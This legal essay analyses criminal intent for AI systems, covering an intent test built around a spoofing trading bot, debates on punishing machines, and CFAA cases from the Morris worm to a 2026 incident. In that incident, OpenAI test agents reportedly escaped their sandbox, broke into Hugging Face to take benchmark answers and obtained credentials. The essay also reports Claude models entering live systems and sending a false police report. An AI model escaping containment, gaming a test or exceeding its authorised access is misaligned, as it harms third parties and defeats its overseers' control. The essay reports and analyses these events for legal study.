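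This is a sensible way to organise an investigation. It is less useful as proof of criminal intent, and Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies concern civil, antitrust and constitutional claims. The three characteristics also differ in how directly they show a person's involvement. If the system had no check on its claims, somebody decided to launch it that way. If it pursued higher payments at the expense of accuracy, that may be an unexpected result of training, and a prosecutor would still have to show that a person knew about it.

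### A test for what a machine intends

The law sometimes judges people's intent by their outward conduct rather than their actual thoughts. Gervais and Nay cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. A legal concept of machine intent could likewise be useful without requiring consciousness, as long as it distinguished the outcomes a system was pursuing from side effects.

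Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Max Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist, proposed a definition of this kind in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The idea is to ask whether the system would still have a reason to act if the outcome were going to happen anyway. In a simplified form, let *V*(*a*) be the payoff the system expects from the act it chose. Let *V*(*b* | *O*ₐ) be the payoff it would expect from an alternative *b* if the outcome *O* turned out exactly as it would have done under *a*. The system intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if, for some alternative *b*,

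*V*(*b* | *O*ₐ) ≥ *V*(*a*)

Suppose a trading system is trying to buy five corn contracts cheaply and will gain $750 if the price falls. If it places large sell orders that it plans to cancel, the price falls 80% of the time. The risk that somebody accepts those orders costs it $100 on average, so its expected gain is 0.8 × $750 − $100 = $500. Without the large orders, the price falls only 10% of the time and the expected gain is $75, so the system places them.

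Now suppose the price would fall 80% of the time whatever the system did. The system could then leave out the large orders, save the $100 and expect $600, which is more than the $500 it expects with them. So by this definition, it placed the large orders in order to push the price down.

By comparison, a pension fund's system might sell 180 contracts because the fund really needs to reduce its risk. The sale is worth $2,000 to the fund but pushes the price down, which costs $300.

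| Choice | Expected payoff | Expected payoff if the price fell just as often without the large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Trading system places the large orders | $500 | $500 |
| Trading system does not | $75 | $600 |
| Fund's system sells 180 contracts | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| Fund's system does not | $0 | −$400 |

If the price were going to fall anyway, the fund's system would still sell, because keeping the contracts would lose $400. The system may predict the fall with near certainty, but it doesn't intend the fall. The test draws roughly the same line as the Model Penal Code does between purpose and knowledge.

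It could also help with Slabe's objection. Engineers who have kept the right version of a system can put it back into the same situation thousands of times in simulation, change one fact and see what the system does. They can study even a single harmful act this way if the simulation is realistic.

The calculation was easy because the payoffs were invented. Nobody has a list of payoffs for a model that learned its behaviour, and the reward used in training may not describe what the finished model pursues. Engineers would have to infer its goals from its choices, which can mislead. A system that has only seen prices fall after large sell orders may keep placing them out of something like habit, even in a simulation where they don't lower the price. The test would then wrongly suggest that the system was never trying to lower the price.

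The answer also depends on which outcome the investigator picks. The trading system intends to move the price, which would matter in a manipulation case. The American spoofing ban instead requires an intent to cancel, which concerns the trader's own next step rather than an effect on the market. For the hospital's AI agent, the important outcome is insurers believing something false. If the agent has only learned that certain codes bring in more money, it may have no representation of anyone's beliefs, and it is hard to say that it was trying to deceive.

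A more fundamental problem is that the test can identify a system's aim but cannot establish guilt. A thermostat passes it, since it would have no reason to switch on the heating if the room were going to warm up anyway. The formula does not test whether the system understood that its aim was wrong or could have been persuaded to give it up. A positive result also describes only the system. Like the trading record of a system that taught itself, it would not show that anyone at the firm shared the aim.

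### Putting the machine on trial

Under Hallevy's third model, the machine itself can be a defendant. Abbott and Sarch quote his view that if an AI system meets every element of an offence, "there is no reason to prevent imposition of criminal liability upon it". Hallevy compares AI systems with companies, which courts already convict although they have no minds of their own. The legal scholar Ying Hu would limit criminal liability for machines to robots that can make morally significant decisions, explain those decisions to people and act without immediate supervision.

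Abbott and Sarch take the proposal to punish the machine seriously, but only for what they call Hard AI Crime, where no identifiable person is to blame. They ask whether punishment would do any good, whether it would be unjust, and whether something else would work better.

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that punishment deters only those who can recognise themselves in the offender who was punished. Abbott and Sarch largely agree that today's AI systems can't do this, but they reply that punishing an AI system could still have the benefit of deterring people. If a court could order the destruction of a valuable AI system, its developers, owners and users would have a reason to prevent it from causing serious harm.

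They also see some value in public condemnation. People readily treat robots as if they had minds, and a victim may feel vindicated when a court declares that what a robot did was wrong. Medieval English law did something comparable when it made a tree forfeit as an accursed thing after a man fell from it to his death. The appeal to condemnation is probably the weakest part of the case, because a verdict that satisfies a victim by blaming the wrong party may also draw attention away from the right one.

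Whether punishing an AI system would be unjust depends on whether it can be culpable. Abbott and Sarch think the law could treat it as culpable by attributing a human's mental state to it, using strict liability, or defining mental states for AI directly. They rely on a narrower legal notion of culpability that already applies to companies, and do not claim that the machine would be morally responsible.

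The comparison with companies fails at sentencing. A company has money, and the people who run it can read a judgment and change how it works. Diamantis observes that algorithms have no bodies to jail and no money to pay fines. Abbott and Sarch adopt the standard definition of punishment from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, which requires pain or something else normally considered unpleasant. There is no good evidence that deletion is unpleasant for a billing system. Deletion may also achieve little. Gervais and Nay note that an AI agent can reappear in another form, so the hospital could have an identical copy running the next morning.

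A court could order the deletion of every copy of an AI system, but the loss would fall on the developer and its other customers. In effect, the developer would pay a large fine without a trial about its own fault. A legislature could instead require each AI system to have a fund for paying penalties, and Abbott and Sarch mention that capital requirements might strengthen deterrence. Roman law had a version of this for enslaved people who ran businesses. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered, but otherwise only up to the value of the property he had given the enslaved person to manage. That rule concerned commercial debts. Compulsory insurance would achieve much the same for AI today without a criminal trial.

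Engineers could in theory build AI systems that respond to punishment, for example by changing their behaviour after a conviction. Abbott and Sarch doubt that this would be the best use of effort, since engineers could try to make the systems obey the law in the first place.

Abbott and Sarch conclude that a coherent case for punishing AI exists but that the drawbacks are too great. Trials of machines could confuse people about what guilt means, harm innocent people connected with the system, and lead to legal rights for AI. Diamantis shares the worry about rights and points to companies, which acquired legal duties and later won protection for political speech and religious belief. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability, because these could provide substantially the same benefits with less disruption.

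That conclusion has held up well, since developers and deployers now have far more warning of what AI agents may do than they had in 2019. In the American states that deny AI legal personality, lawmakers would have to change the law before a court could try a program. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 469, would both deny AI legal personality and make owners or users responsible for harm their AI systems cause. A rule like that settles who should pay, but to convict an owner of a serious crime, a prosecutor would still need a statute that defines the offence and the state of mind it requires.

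## Computer break-ins by programs and AI agents, from the Morris worm to Hugging Face

American prosecutors can charge computer break-ins under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. 1030, which usually requires one state of mind for getting into the computer and another for the harm done there. One of the first people convicted under the Act was a student whose program did far more damage than he had planned. In 2026 lawyers began to debate whether it could also apply to OpenAI, whose AI agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to.

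### What the CFAA requires

Five of the Act's offences could matter when software breaks into a computer:

| Provision | Getting in | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation, or beyond it | The person obtains information; no separate mental state |
| (a)(4) | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | The access furthers the fraud and gains something of value |
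| (a)(5)(A) | No access needed, but the person knowingly sends a program, code or command | Intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Reckless damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage and loss; no mental state |

These offences cover nearly any computer connected to the internet. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so copying alone may not count as damage.

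Suppose a former employee uses a colleague's password to log in to her old company's server and look up her replacement's salary. She has committed an (a)(2) offence. If she notices that the server is struggling, carries on and crashes the payroll system, she has also caused damage recklessly. If nobody could have predicted the crash, (a)(5)(C) still covers it. But if she reached the server by accident after mistyping an address, she is guilty of none of these offences, even if the payroll system crashed. Only (a)(5)(A) does not require access, and it requires that she intended the damage.

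Justice Department policy likewise requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

### The Morris worm

Robert Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell. In November 1988 he released a self-copying program, or worm, from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from him. He wanted to show how weak computer network security was, and he meant the worm to spread widely without interfering with anyone's work.

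Morris had the worm check whether a computer already had a copy, to keep copies from piling up. A programmer could have blocked the worm by making a computer always answer yes, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one in seven times it got that answer. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

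The law at the time made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and, by damaging information or preventing its use, cause a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. An earlier version of the statute had repeated the mental-state requirement before describing the harm, but Congress removed the repetition in 1986.

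Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authority, since he had accounts on some of the network's computers. The court answered that he had designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account. He did not pick each computer and was not at a keyboard when the worm entered it, but he planned for it to enter strangers' computers. Coscia's intent likewise covered 450,000 orders that he did not type himself.

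In 1994 Congress split the damage offences into intentional and reckless damage, and for two years it was a crime to knowingly send a program while recklessly disregarding the risk that it would do damage. In 1996 Congress moved to roughly the present scheme, in which recklessness is enough only if the person intentionally broke in. The repealed wording would fit a case about a runaway AI agent better than current law does, although a prosecutor would still have to show that someone knowingly sent something to a computer. Morris would be at least as easy to convict today. His one-in-seven rule suggests that he had thought about the worm multiplying, which would help to prove recklessness, though (a)(5)(C) does not require it.

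### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent tries to turn each of hundreds of real software flaws into a working attack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards. The agents got out of their closed test environment and reached the internet. According to *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and they broke in and took them.

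In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that, besides the answers, the AI agents obtained confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems.

Accounts of the attack's scale differ. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. Cohen and colleagues report about 17,000 actions in under two days. LASST alleges that roughly 700 AI agents took part, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST's complaint also quotes OpenAI's technical report, which says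 that the agents went from a first foothold to administrator-level access in under 13 hours.

OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. Hugging Face had at first blamed an unknown "external AI agent" and reportedly suspected that a leading AI laboratory was involved.

What OpenAI knew before July matters more to a prosecutor. Cohen and colleagues, writing before OpenAI published its technical report, date the escape to 9 July. LASST alleges that AI agents had already reached the internet in May. The table combines LASST's dates with those in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also includes dates for a separate incident in Australia, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After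 OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | AI agents have reached the internet by this date (LASST) |
| 18 June | An OpenAI model enters a restricted Medicare statistics portal in Australia |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised part of its test system offline (LASST) |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests (LASST) |
| 10–11 July | AI agents break into Hugging Face (LASST) |
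| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| August | OpenAI becomes aware of the Australian incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the Australian agency |

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own test records. It found that Claude models had got into the live systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told that the tests were offline.

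More cases followed. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, says that OpenAI's AI tried to breach the University of New Mexico's digital library and that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, adds incidents at the RubyGems software repository and the Wikimedia Foundation, and one in which AI agents reached the store of OpenAI's own passwords and keys. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, cites reports of tens of thousands of possible incidents, but that figure covers many kinds of problematic behaviour.

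### Did anyone intend the access?

The test's design suggests that OpenAI did not plan a break-in. Coscia's programs made him money by doing what he had asked for, whereas OpenAI's AI agents spoiled the test they were taking, because a score obtained by copying the answers was of no use to the company. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI had left off the filters that normally keep its models from dangerous hacking, but this suggests at most that OpenAI accepted a risk, since a company measuring what a model can do has an obvious reason to leave them off.

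That sounds like recklessness, and Cohen and colleagues think (a)(5)(B) offers a plausible theory. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk by having a highly capable model exploit software flaws with its safeguards deliberately disabled and some connection to the outside.

However, recklessness in that offence applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must first prove that a person intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers without authorisation, and on the reported facts nobody at OpenAI did, even if someone there carelessly failed to stop the AI agents from doing so. The prosecutor would also have to prove damage. LASST alleges that the agents uploaded a malicious dataset, which might qualify if it impaired Hugging Face's systems, but copying the answers probably would not.

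Cohen and colleagues also rely on *Morris*, because the worm did its damage without further direction from its creator. The case supports their argument less than they suggest, because Morris meant the worm to enter other people's computers and was surprised only by the harm, whereas OpenAI was surprised by the access itself. In their other example, a 2021 civil case, a court found CFAA intent adequately alleged against Porsche over a remote software update that damaged a car. Porsche, like Morris, had intended the access but not the damage.

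A reckless company therefore faces less risk of prosecution under the CFAA than it would if its AI agent had killed someone. Suppose the AI agents had guessed that the answers were on a hospital's server and had shut down its dosing system while breaking in. If a patient died, prosecutors could charge manslaughter without having to show that anyone intended the access. Their evidence could be substantial if, as LASST alleges, OpenAI restarted the tests two days after taking a compromised system offline. OpenAI would answer that somebody has to measure these abilities before release, and that it had dealt with the problem it had found. A jury would want to know how thoroughly OpenAI had checked.

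### Other routes to a guilty mind

The researchers who ran the test were doing their jobs for OpenAI's benefit, so *respondeat superior* would easily make the company liable for a crime they committed. But attribution through employees fails at its first step, which requires that one of them committed the whole offence, including the intentional access.

Accomplice liability requires a principal who committed the crime, and the AI agents are not persons who can commit one. For the same reason, 700 of them working together are not a conspiracy. Someone who "willfully" causes a criminal act can be liable without a guilty principal, but that rule applies here only if somebody at OpenAI wanted the break-in.

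The doctrine of collective knowledge might help a little. One engineer may have known that AI agents had got out before, and another that the tests were about to restart. Together, these facts would show that the company knew of a danger, but they fall well short of showing that it intended to enter Hugging Face. The most damaging knowledge was in the AI agents' records. LASST's complaint cites a report by METR, a research nonprofit, which found that some agents had reasoned that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Another had called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". Such notes would be strong evidence of guilt if an employee had written them. But under the doctrine as courts have stated it, notes that no employee has read do not count towards what the company knows.

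LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz reports. To prove willful blindness under the *Global-Tech* test, LASST would need to show that a particular person thought it highly probable that the AI agents would enter outsiders' computers and took steps to avoid finding out. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. Whether a person ignored the signs or missed them is important, because someone who missed them was at most negligent. Someone who restarted the tests believing, even carelessly, that the problem was fixed was not willfully blind either.

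The CFAA offence in (a)(5)(C) imposes strict liability for the damage but still requires intentional access, so it is no easier to use against OpenAI than the recklessness offence. Slabe's proposed offence would fit much better. OpenAI developed the models and deployed them internally, so if the harm passed the statutory threshold, the company would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

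### When it happens again

Lawyers disagree about whether the CFAA could apply if this happened again. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubted that changing the law would necessarily help, because such statutes are supposed to treat all technologies alike.

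Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on privacy and AI governance, thinks only the first company could say it did not know its AI agents might do this. After a second, third or fourth case, he told Johnson, "we can't say that anymore", and a further break-in would be at least knowing. The law firm Alston & Bird is more cautious in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). It considers intent hard to prove when an AI agent does something nobody anticipated, but says earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or repeated signs of unauthorised behaviour could affect the analysis.

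Kajunju is right that ignorance becomes harder to claim, but an earlier incident counts only against a company that already knew about it when it started the next test. Although OpenAI's model entered the Australian portal three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reportedly learned of this only in August, so the incident is not evidence of what anyone knew in July. California's complaint says that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since July, but the attacks themselves may have happened earlier. The alleged escapes onto the internet in May and June are more useful to a prosecutor, though reaching the internet is different from breaking into somebody's server.

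A person can also know that break-ins will happen sometimes without knowing that one is about to happen. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer in one test run in 1,000. A researcher who starts a run can honestly think a break-in very unlikely. Over 5,000 runs, however, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. The head of the testing programme would then know that the programme was going to cause break-ins.

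Even that would not obviously satisfy the CFAA, which requires intentional access. In 1986 Congress changed the access requirement from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to protect people who enter someone else's files by mistake. Kajunju's argument would fit better under California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, which covers a person who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it.

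By far the clearest case would be a company that watches the break-in happen. If an engineer sees an AI agent moving through a stranger's server and leaves it running because the results are interesting, the prosecutor can point to a person who knew the facts and chose to let the access continue. The dispute would then be over whether letting it run amounts to accessing the server. Amazon's civil suit against Perplexity, whose AI-powered browser, Comet, shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts, offers some support. As Alston & Bird explain, the court granted a preliminary injunction, mainly because the access had allegedly continued after Amazon expressly forbade it. The court did not ask whether a person had directed each visit. But Perplexity had built its browser to enter those accounts, and the injunction was on hold pending an appeal when the law firm wrote in July 2026.

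Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for treating the break-in as a crime. He told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's conduct, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". He is right about the conduct, but the substitution also supplies the missing mental state, because an employee's intent becomes the company's under *respondeat superior* and an AI agent's does not. Diamantis's proposal on "employed" algorithms would make Ohm's substitution part of the law.

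### The executive order and the lawsuits

On 2 June 2026, five weeks before the break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. It expressly includes using AI agents to obtain data illegally, if someone then uses the data unlawfully. Cohen and colleagues think the order adds to companies' exposure. It may make prosecutors more eager to bring cases, but it does not change the elements of any offence. Its wording also seems aimed at people who set out to break in using AI agents, and their intent is already easy enough to prove.

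LASST filed its suit in San Francisco on 29 September. It argues that OpenAI broke section 502 and thereby California's Unfair Competition Law. LASST cites Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, to answer the objection that the AI agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking. Under that section, if a defendant developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, "it shall not be a defense" that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

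Section 1714.46 applies to civil cases, so a defendant in a criminal trial could still argue that the AI acted on its own. Even in a civil case, the section only removes a defence, and LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. This is why Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a claim that OpenAI knew its AI agents were running amok. Another obstacle is that LASST was not the victim. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing.

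LASST asks for an order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, either itself or through its AI agents. It does not seek damages. If a court made such an order, any later break-in would raise the issue of contempt, and OpenAI would find it hard to claim that it had not been warned. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards. These claims avoid the problem of proving intent under the hacking statutes. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. According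 to Stanciuc, the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because the complaint's opening pages do not give the number of tests OpenAI ran, the date of each loss of control, or the number that reached anyone else's computer. The state blames OpenAI for these gaps, saying that the company answered its subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents. If Bonta's lawyers obtain the internal records, they could learn who knew what before 7 July, which criminal prosecutors would also want to know.

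OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting AI agents that depart from its instructions. This reply may help OpenAI with a judge deciding whether to order changes. If the company were charged over a future break-in, the reply could also be used against it, because a company that says the whole industry knows about a problem cannot easily claim that it didn't know.

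### Criminal inquiries in the United States and abroad

The publicly known American inquiries into the break-in appear to be civil or political. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena under consumer-protection law, according to *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala). Delaware's Department of Justice has also served an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes that an AI agent had left itself about escaping its controls. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless," according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026).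 Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI began with the university shooting, not the break-in. Federal prosecutors often investigate in secret, so the lack of an announcement does not rule out a criminal inquiry.

British prosecutors would face much the same obstacle as American ones. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intend to secure access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya doubts that anyone at OpenAI had that intent and knowledge, and sees a possible gap in the law for people who recklessly or negligently release a system that can do real harm. Under section 3, recklessness about impairing a computer is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised, so the section leaves the same gap as the CFAA. In 2018 Singapore's committee proposed an offence of creating a danger by rashly or negligently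 making or using a program. Such an offence would partly fill the gap, but only where life or safety was at risk.

Australia has gone furthest towards considering a prosecution. In September its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an inquiry into the Medicare incident would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November it was clear that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the *Guardian*. The government has not published the review's findings, so its reasons are unclear, but Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data also requires an intention to cause the access.

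The government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. One asks officials to explore a new offence for AI developers. A company could be guilty if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes such an offence as a world first. The offence resembles Slabe's and, as described, would not require anyone to have intended the access. If the Hugging Face break-in came to trial under such a law, much of the argument would be about what OpenAI did between 5 and 7 July.
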